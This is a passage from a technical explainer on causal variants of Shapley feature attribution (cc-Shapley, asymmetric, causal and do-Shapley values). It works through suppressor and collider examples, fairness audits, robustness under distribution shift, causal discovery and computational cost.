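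A good model also need not use every feature in the Markov blanket. Ewald and colleagues describe a feature that affects only how widely the target varies around its average. This feature belongs to the blanket, but a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, so it can ignore the feature.

### Features that matter only in combination

The two coins from earlier sections are a counterexample to the association property. Let X₁ and X₂ be the coins, each now coded as +1 or −1, and let the target be their product. Given either coin alone, the expected target is zero. Together the coins determine the target, and each has a conditional Shapley value of half the target's value. Under the association property, all of this credit is false, even though both coins cause the target.

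The counterexample matters for scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues mention that attribution might reveal that a disease depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors. If none of these factors is associated with the disease on its own, a method that satisfies their property can't give credit to any of them.

Such an exact balance is unusual. If X₂ is +1 in 60% of cases, X₁ has a correlation of 0.2 with the target, and a test with a few hundred cases would probably detect it. X₁ then satisfies the property, although it explains only 4% of the target's variance on its own.

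Martin and Haufe prove a weaker property for the causal scores they propose: a feature receives zero if the diagram has no open path between it and the target when nothing is held fixed. Breakfast therefore receives zero, but X₁ can receive credit because it has an arrow into the target. This criterion is better than association for finding causes, but applying it requires a diagram.

Without a diagram, we can at least separate interactions from dependence using the split proposed by König and colleagues. The table shows this split for the explained variance a model loses when we remove a feature and refit, as a share of the target's variance.

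| Feature | Explained alone | From interaction | From dependence | Lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ in the product example | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X in the standard example, s² = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Attendance at the review session | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

X₁ stands apart in this table, but the suppressor and attendance still look alike.

The same ambiguity arises with real data. König and colleagues predicted the quality of 6,496 wines from ten chemical measurements and found that residual sugar mattered mainly in combination with other features, especially density. They explain that sugar and density tend to rise together but have opposing effects on quality, which cancel unless the model has both measurements. But alcohol lowers density, so if tasters prefer stronger wines, the model could be using density to estimate alcohol and sugar to correct that estimate, much as knowing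 about breakfast helps correct a glucose reading. We can't tell which explanation is right from how the score is divided among the features.

### Four tasks

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list the belief that explanation methods "can be wrong" as a misconception. In their view, each method describes some formal aspect of a model, and confusion arises when people don't say whether they aim to explain the prediction or the target. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the question of which of two attributions is correct "usually ill-posed". Haufe and colleagues object that if importance is defined as whatever an algorithm outputs, no output can count as an error.

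Both sides want researchers to start from a purpose, so they disagree less than they seem to. Freiesleben and König also criticise scores that depend on how a model behaves far from its training data, so they are not simply defending the model-based view. The table compares what the two views imply for X in the standard example.

| Task | If association is required | If use by the model is enough | Better answer for X |
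|---|---|---|---|
| Find causes of the target | Discard X | Investigate X | Discard it |
| Check for a forbidden feature | Pass the model | Flag the model | Depends on what the rule forbids |
| Decide what to measure | Stop measuring X | Keep measuring X | Keep it, if Z is also measured |
| Predict failure when X shifts | Expect no problem | Expect a problem | Depends on what else changes |

Association is a useful but weak filter for finding causes. It removes X but keeps Z, which is an effect of the target, so changing Z would not change the target. Chen and colleagues tested their recommendation for scientific discovery on gene activity in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. For a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, conditional Shapley values recovered more of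 the 40 than marginal ones did. But no gene was an effect of the response, so none could be a suppressor in the way X is. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of spreading credit among correlated features, but it does not show that conditional values are safe from collider bias.

An auditor who uses marginal Shapley values to check for a forbidden feature can flag a model whose output is unrelated to that feature and clear one whose output is correlated with it. Let X now stand for a protected characteristic, Y for ability and Z for a test score that both affect. The model that includes X predicts (Z − X)/2, which is unrelated to X, but its marginal Shapley value for X is −X/2. Without X, the best model predicts Z/3. Its marginal Shapley value for X is zero, but its output has a correlation of 0.58 with X.

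Clark and colleagues argue that including race or sex only to remove its influence from predictions of reoffending may be desirable. But the model with X gives different predictions to two people with the same test score if they differ in X, so a rule that people with equal scores must be treated alike would forbid it. The model without X would be forbidden if the rule were instead that predictions must not be associated with X. The auditor has to know which rule applies, and can then check it by comparing predictions for people with equal scores or by measuring the association between predictions and X.

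Conditional values can reveal indirect links. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from four features in a US health survey of 25,535 people. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. They note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such links. Conditional values also depend on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a sensitive feature to the list can change the credit given to the others even when every prediction stays the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which calculates both versions for models of US census data, still calls the choice between them "a source of controversy".

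The relevant quantity for deciding whether to measure a feature is the accuracy lost after refitting without it. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease and which are needed to predict it accurately. These two questions require different scores. In the wine data, citric acid was among the best predictors on its own, but removing it barely reduced accuracy because other measurements contained the same information. X, by contrast, is worth measuring only alongside Z. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, warns that their meaning depends on whether the method shuffles a feature, resamples it or refits the model.

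Predicting whether a model will fail under a shift requires knowing what will change. *Learning causal representations for robust domain adaptation* (2020) suggests that features chosen using the Markov blanket may be more robust in changing environments than those chosen by association. In the standard example with s² = 1, this holds for some changes but not for others. The table gives the squared error of models trained before the change.

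| What changes after training | Model with X and Z | Model with Z only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The average of X rises by 2 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| The effect of X on Z doubles | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| X stops affecting Z | 0.75 | 0.56 |

If only the average of X changes, Z changes with it and the subtraction still works. A large score for X is then a false warning, and removing X would make the model more fragile. If X stops affecting Z, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. X's score at training time is the same in each case.

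Clark and colleagues found similar robustness in tests with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles whose brightness they altered. When brightness was linked to the type of object during training, the networks' probability of ranking a random pair correctly fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the link was removed. Networks trained with brightness balanced across the two types scored between 0.89 and 0.90 in all three test settings. Clark and colleagues conclude that "correcting" a model that uses a feature only for suppression would be unnecessary and could reduce its accuracy. Their tests changed how often each type of image was altered, but not how the alteration affected the pixels, so they don't cover the kind of change in the last two rows of the table. Clark and colleagues warn that shifts in suppressors can also harm a model.

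## Causal Shapley values and the diagram they require

A suppressor and a real cause of the target can produce identical data, so no method that uses only the data or a fitted model can reliably tell them apart. Several variants of the Shapley value therefore add a causal diagram. *FADO* (2026) cites a technical report from Columbia University's Causal AI Lab that proves, more broadly, that no explanation method, including SHAP and LIME, can meet all of the report's requirements without causal assumptions.

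Martin and Haufe designed one of these variants, cc-Shapley, specifically to remove collider bias. The "cc" stands for "causal context", where the context is the set of features already known when the method adds the feature it is scoring. Conditional Shapley values condition on the observed values of those features, whereas cc-Shapley sets the values by intervention.

### How cc-Shapley works

For a feature X and a context S, the method calculates

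E(Y | X, do(S)) − E(Y | do(S)),

which is the change in the expected target when we observe X after setting the features in S. The calculation has five steps:

1. Start from a causal diagram with an equation for each variable. If the equations are unknown, estimate them by regressing each variable on the variables with arrows into it.
2. Choose a feature to score and a context. Replace the equations of the context features with random draws from their usual joint distribution.
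3. Generate data from the changed equations. Train one model to predict the target from the context alone, and another to predict it from the context and the scored feature.
4. Subtract the first prediction from the second.
5. Repeat this for every context and average the differences with the usual Shapley weights.

In the standard linear example with s² = 1, X scores 0 when X = 2 and Z = 3. To score X in the context of Z, we replace Z with random draws that have the same variance but no connection to X or Y. Neither X nor Z helps to predict Y in the new data, so adding X doesn't change the prediction. Adding X with no context doesn't change it either, because X and Y are independent.

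To score Z in the context of X, we draw X at random, which changes nothing because X has no causes. The prediction rises from 0 to (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. With no context, the prediction from Z alone is Z/3 = 1. Averaging 0.5 and 1 gives Z a score of 0.75. The method still uses X to remove noise from Z, but gives Z the credit.

The method observes the scored feature but never sets it. If the method set Z as well, Z would score 0, because changing an effect of Y does not change Y.

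The proof that unconnected features score zero uses the path rules from the first section. Setting a feature removes every arrow into it, so no context feature can be a common effect or a consequence of one. Holding the context fixed therefore cannot open a path, and removing arrows cannot create one. A feature that had no open path to the target in the original diagram still has none, so every difference is zero and so is their average.

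Martin and Haufe also prove two shortcuts. The first applies if no directed path leads from the context to the target or the scored feature. Setting the context then has no effect on either, and the term equals the feature's contribution on its own. In the earlier diabetes simulation, both blood measurements are consequences of BMI and diabetes, so every term for BMI equals BMI's contribution on its own. For the patient whose BMI received about −20 points, BMI now receives +14. The second shortcut applies if no open path from the context to the target or the scored feature starts with an arrow pointing into the context. Setting the context is then the same as observing it, and ordinary training on the original data is enough.

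With the first shortcut, scoring X does not always require a full diagram. It is enough to know that the other features come after both X and the target, for instance because someone measured them later.

The diagram also separates two cases that looked alike when we split scores into interaction and dependence. In the exam example, attending the review session adds two points, but attendance alone predicts nothing. Suppose that doing the homework influences attendance, and that a quarter of those who did it attend. For a student who did both, attendance changes the expected result by 0 before homework is set and by 1.5 points after, so its score is the average, 0.75, and it keeps its credit, unlike X.

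In the example of training, skill and pay, cc-Shapley gives training a score of 0.5 for each unit above average. This equals training's true effect on skill, whereas the regression that included pay gave training a coefficient of −0.25.

### Scores that do not add up to the prediction

Ordinary Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In the standard example that difference is 0.5, but the cc-Shapley scores add up to 0.75. The sum is 0.25 higher because the conditional version gave X a score of −0.25, which cc-Shapley removes without adjusting the score of Z. The gap varies between cases. With X = −2 and Z = 3, the prediction is 2.5 and the scores add up to 1.75.

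The gap can be much larger when several features carry the same information. Suppose ten instruments each measure Y with independent noise of variance 1, and each reads 1.1. The best prediction is 1. No instrument affects another or the target, so cc-Shapley gives each one the 0.55 it would contribute alone, and the scores total 5.5. Here cc-Shapley gives the same result as examining the features one at a time. An analyst can't read its scores as shares of a prediction, or add the scores of several features to get the importance of the group.

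Martin and Haufe accept this drawback because the method depends on treating the scored feature differently from its context. It must observe the scored feature so that effects of the target don't score zero, and set the context so that suppressors don't receive credit. In the standard example, any method that gives X zero and whose scores add up to the prediction must give Z exactly 0.5, so Z's score cannot reflect that Z alone would predict 1.

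A positive score also doesn't show that a feature affects the target. Z scores 0.75 even though it is an effect of Y, and a feature that only shares a cause with the target can score above zero.

cc-Shapley also does not remove bias that arose when the data were collected, because its term with no context is an ordinary association in the sample. In Berkson's hospital patients, gallbladder disease would still count as evidence against diabetes unless the analyst also modelled admission. Martin and Haufe assume that the diagram leaves out no common causes, and acknowledge that this is usually an oversimplification.

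### Other ways to use a diagram

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) proposes changing only the orders over which a Shapley value averages. Ordinary Shapley values give equal credit to two features that carry the same information, even if one causes the other. The asymmetric version keeps only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the standard example, X causes Z, so the only remaining order puts X first. Adding X changes nothing, so Z receives the whole 0.5.

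Asymmetric Shapley values need only partial causal knowledge, and they still add up to the prediction. Frye and colleagues tested them on a neural network that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used only the orders in which age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, which are one in 495 of all possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

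The restriction can also remove credit that a feature should arguably keep. Suppose an infection causes inflammation, which causes fever, and a model predicts infection from the other two. Inflammation always comes before fever, and fever adds nothing once inflammation is known, so fever scores zero. If the chain instead ran from a feature through a middle variable to the target, the feature would come first and receive its full contribution. Martin and Haufe criticise this inconsistency. In both cases, cc-Shapley gives the feature farther from the target half of what it contributes on its own.

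Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders but change the payoff to

v(S) = E(model output | do(S)).

Causal Shapley values are computed by setting the known features instead of observing them, and the other features respond according to the diagram. In the standard example, setting X to 2 raises the average of Z to 2, so the expected output is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Setting Z to 3 leaves the average of X at 0, so the expected output is 1.5. Setting X to 2 as well then lowers the output to 0.5. X contributes 0 when it is set first and −1 when it is set second, so its score is the average, −0.5. The score for Z is 1.

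The method can split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. For X, the direct effect is −1, the same as its marginal Shapley value. The indirect effect through Z is 0 or +1 depending on the order, so it averages +0.5.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted similar rentals for a day in October and a day in December 2012, both with temperatures of about 13°C. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature and gave nearly the same explanation for each. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, since 13°C is warm for December but not for October.

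They also found that asymmetric values can jump when an analyst adds an arrow with zero strength. If a model computes the XOR of two fair coins and outputs 1, each coin scores 1/4. Declaring that the first coin comes before the second changes these scores to 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model are the same. Causal Shapley values and cc-Shapley values both stay at 1/4.

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply the same idea to the target itself. Their do-Shapley value is

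φ(j) = sum over S of w(S) × [E(Y | do(S and j)) − E(Y | do(S))],

where w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. (The comparison by Martin and Haufe misprints the last term as E(Y | do(j)).) Jung and colleagues prove that this is the only measure that satisfies four requirements:

- The scores add up to the expected target when all the features are set, measured from its ordinary average.
- A feature with no causal effect on the target scores zero.
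- Two features with the same causal effects score the same.
- The scores of any set of features approximate, as closely as possible, the effect of setting that whole set.

Their definition assumes that the target comes last in the causal order, which rules out Z in the standard example. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) extends it by proving that any feature without a directed path to the target scores zero, which includes both X and Z. Zero is the right score for someone deciding what to change, but a blood test that reveals a disease would also score zero.

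| Method | How it treats known features | Score of X | Score of Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | Sets them and follows the model's output | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Observes them, causes before effects | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do-Shapley values | Sets them and follows the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley values | Sets the context, observes the scored feature | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

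*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) divides up the target's uncertainty instead of a single prediction, so its method does not fit in the table. The method measures how much each variable adds to what it inherits from its causes. If a delay to train A delays train B, which then delays train C, the intrinsic contribution of B is only the extra delay that starts with B. In the standard example, all the uncertainty about Y comes from Y's own noise, so X and Z contribute nothing. The method also gives X zero when applied to the best model's output, (Y + U)/2, because X has cancelled out.

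### The same data under another diagram

The section on conditional Shapley values described a second diagram that produces the same data as the standard example. In it, X and Z both cause Y, and two effects of X cancel. The best model is still (Z − X)/2, but the four methods respond differently to the new diagram for the same case.

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values do not change, because they use only the arrows among the features, and X causes Z in both diagrams. The do-Shapley values change from 0 and 0 to −0.5 and 1, matching the causal Shapley values. The causal Shapley value of −0.5 for X therefore correctly describes X's causal contribution to Y in the second diagram. In the original diagram, it describes only the model's output, and reading it as a statement about Y would repeat the mistake that collider bias causes. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in the breakfast example,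 where causal Shapley values counted a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes.

The cc-Shapley score of X changes from 0 to −0.5, while that of Z stays at 0.75. In the second diagram, setting Z to 3 gives an expected Y of 1.5, and learning that X = 2 lowers this to 0.5. The method can distinguish a harmful feature from a suppressor only because the analyst has specified which diagram is correct.

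### Tests of cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models, each with eight features and a target. For each model, they estimated how strongly one feature, X₁, predicts the target on its own, with a second feature X₂ observed, and with X₂ set from outside. They used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to estimate each model's diagram from 30,000 cases, rather than giving the method the true diagram.

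In the models where X₂ acted mainly as a common effect, observing X₂ usually moved the coefficient of X₁ far from its value when X₁ was used alone, whereas intervening to set X₂ left the coefficient almost unchanged.

Theory predicts this result when the diagram is right, so the experiment mainly tests whether the whole procedure works with an estimated diagram. It worked, but under favourable conditions. The relations were linear, there were no hidden variables, and the noise had a sharply peaked, non-normal distribution of the kind DirectLiNGAM needs. The experiment also compared single coefficients computed with one context feature, not full cc-Shapley scores, and it had no independent measure of X₁'s true importance.

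The second test used measurements of signalling proteins in cells, published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005, and a diagram from earlier research. Martin and Haufe sorted each protein's concentration into three levels and left out three proteins whose connections were uncertain. They then predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven.

For the protein Jnk, all the methods roughly agreed. High levels of P38 often received negative conditional Shapley values, which did not match the association between P38 alone and PKA. PKC alone had a slightly positive association, but its conditional values were mixed or negative. The cc-Shapley values were closer to these single-protein associations and stayed slightly positive for PKC.

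The diagram contains several common effects of these proteins and PKA, so collider bias is a plausible explanation. But nobody knows the true importance of each protein, and cc-Shapley's term with no context partly builds in agreement with single-protein associations. Martin and Haufe also calculated the scores on cases generated from equations they had fitted to the data, so an error in the diagram would affect both the generated cases and the interventions on them. The experiment shows that the choice of method matters on realistic data, but not which method is right.

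In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods against a known answer in simulated data. They calculated how the expected output changes when one feature is set to its value and the features with no causes of their own are held fixed. Their new method and causal Shapley values ranked the features most accurately. But the target was a weighted sum of some of the features, so no feature was an effect of the target. The simulation therefore did not test the standard example, where a feature and the target have a common effect.

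### Finding a common effect from data

All these methods need someone to supply the arrows. Data can sometimes provide them, because a common effect leaves a pattern that a chain or a fork does not. Suppose X and Y are each associated with Z:

| Structure | X and Y on their own | X and Y given Z |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y or the reverse | Dependent | Independent |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | Dependent | Independent |
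| Common effect, X → Z ← Y | Independent | Dependent |

If X and Y are independent on their own but become dependent once Z is known, the arrows must point into Z. The standard example meets this condition, since X and Y have a correlation of 0 on their own and −0.5 given Z.

The rule assumes that the data are faithful to the diagram, meaning that variables are never independent just because effects cancel exactly. The second diagram above produces the same pattern by cancellation, and this assumption is our only reason to reject it. Hidden causes weaken the conclusion slightly, because the M-shaped structure produces the same pattern even though X and Y don't affect Z. The pattern still shows that Z causes neither of them, so cc-Shapley would correctly give X zero.

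The rule does not help when X and Y are directly linked. Training, skill and pay are all associated with one another, and each pair stays associated when we hold the third variable fixed, so there is no independence to find. All six possible causal orders fit equally well if the relations are linear and the noise is normal. The BMI example has the same structure. The rule therefore fails where a mistake would be most misleading, because collider bias can give a real cause the wrong sign in these cases.

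DirectLiNGAM can sometimes recover the arrows here from the shape of the noise. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be X plus independent noise that is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we predict Y from X, the error is the noise, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best line is Y/2. The error is then 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0, so its size depends on Y, which shows that this is the wrong direction. If X and the noise are both normal, the errors are independent of the predictor in both directions, and the method cannot determine which is right.

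The rule fails in a different way for XOR. If Z is 1 when two fair coins differ, every pair of the three variables is independent, and every pair becomes completely dependent once we know the third. This pattern is the same for all three variables, so we can't use it to tell which one is the common effect. A program that first looks for associated pairs would find none and draw no arrows.

### Weak tests and hidden selection

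In practice, an analyst has to judge independence from a limited sample. Suppose the noise variance s² in the standard example is 9. The correlation between X and Y given Z is then −0.1. With 100 cases, a test at the usual 5% level would detect it about one time in six, and detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 800 cases. When s² is 1, about 30 cases are enough for the same detection rate.

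A weak test can also lead a program to infer a common effect that doesn't exist. In a chain X → Z → Y where each link has a correlation of 0.3, X and Y have a correlation of 0.09. With 100 cases, a test detects each link about 86% of the time but the association between X and Y only about 14% of the time. A program that detects both links but no association between X and Y may conclude that Z is their common effect, and X would then lose all its credit despite being a real cause. Also requiring X and Y to be significantly dependent given Z would prevent most of these mistakes, but the program would then usually reach no conclusion.

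The way data were selected can mislead a program that searches them for a causal diagram. Among Berkson's hospital patients, two unrelated diseases are associated even before the program holds any recorded variable fixed, so it would draw a link between them.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) infers its causal diagram from data with a standard search procedure called the PC algorithm, then uses the estimated strength of the arrows to adjust each feature's credit. Any error in the search carries over into the scores. Frye and colleagues describe the performance of such methods as highly variable and recommend using whatever causal relations are already known. The order of events is often the most reliable source of this knowledge. If a patient eats breakfast before a blood test, the reading cannot have affected the breakfast. When several diagrams remain plausible, an analyst can calculate the scores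 under each one and check whether the conclusion changes.

A causal diagram makes little sense for some data. Martin and Haufe point out that each variable needs a fixed meaning across the dataset, which the pixels of a photograph do not have.

### The cost of computing the scores

Even with a known diagram, the number of models to train grows quickly with the number of features. In the form that Martin and Haufe describe, cc-Shapley trains two models for every combination of a feature and a context, which means 896 models for the seven proteins, about 10,000 for 10 features and about 21 million for 20. They suggest that approximations could help but do not test any.

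Earlier methods for computing do-Shapley values needed a separate formula, and often separate models, for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and use it to simulate every intervention. They also skip redundant interventions. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A has no effect on Y once B is set, so the results for B alone and for A and B together are the same. On random diagrams, this made the calculation about ten times as fast as evaluating every set from scratch and twice as fast as storing repeated results. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, the running time fell only from 26 minutes to 21.

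Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, group sets of features that have the same effect and evaluate each group only once, so the time needed depends on the number of groups. A chain of 20 features has about 20 groups, but if all 20 affect the target directly, there are more than a million. Across 156 real datasets, the number was often well below the maximum. They estimated the diagrams for these datasets and treated them as correct, so the results are evidence about speed, not about whether the scores are right.

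They also simplify the check of whether observational data alone can determine the scores, which hidden common causes may prevent. They prove that checking the effect of setting each feature separately is enough. For 20 features, this takes 20 checks instead of up to about a million.

These savings do not carry over directly to cc-Shapley. They rely on discarding features that have no effect on the target, and cc-Shapley exists largely to score such features.

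Asymmetric Shapley values can take less computation than ordinary ones because the diagram rules out many orders. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that, for some kinds of model, they can be computed in polynomial time even where ordinary Shapley values are intractable. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) calculates the weight of each set of features by counting the orders the diagram allows, and handles large numbers of genes by treating groups of them as single features.

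The method of Michiels and colleagues is a version of integrated gradients that also passes credit back from each feature to its causes. It does not use sets or orders of features. In the standard example, with zero as the reference input, X gets −1 for its direct effect and +1 for its effect through Z, for a total of 0. Z gets 0.5 for the part of its value that X does not explain. These scores match the asymmetric Shapley values and add up to the prediction. Michiels and colleagues report that the method reduced running times from hours to minutes, which makes it practical for data on thousands of genes. It still requires a diagram of how the features affect one another.
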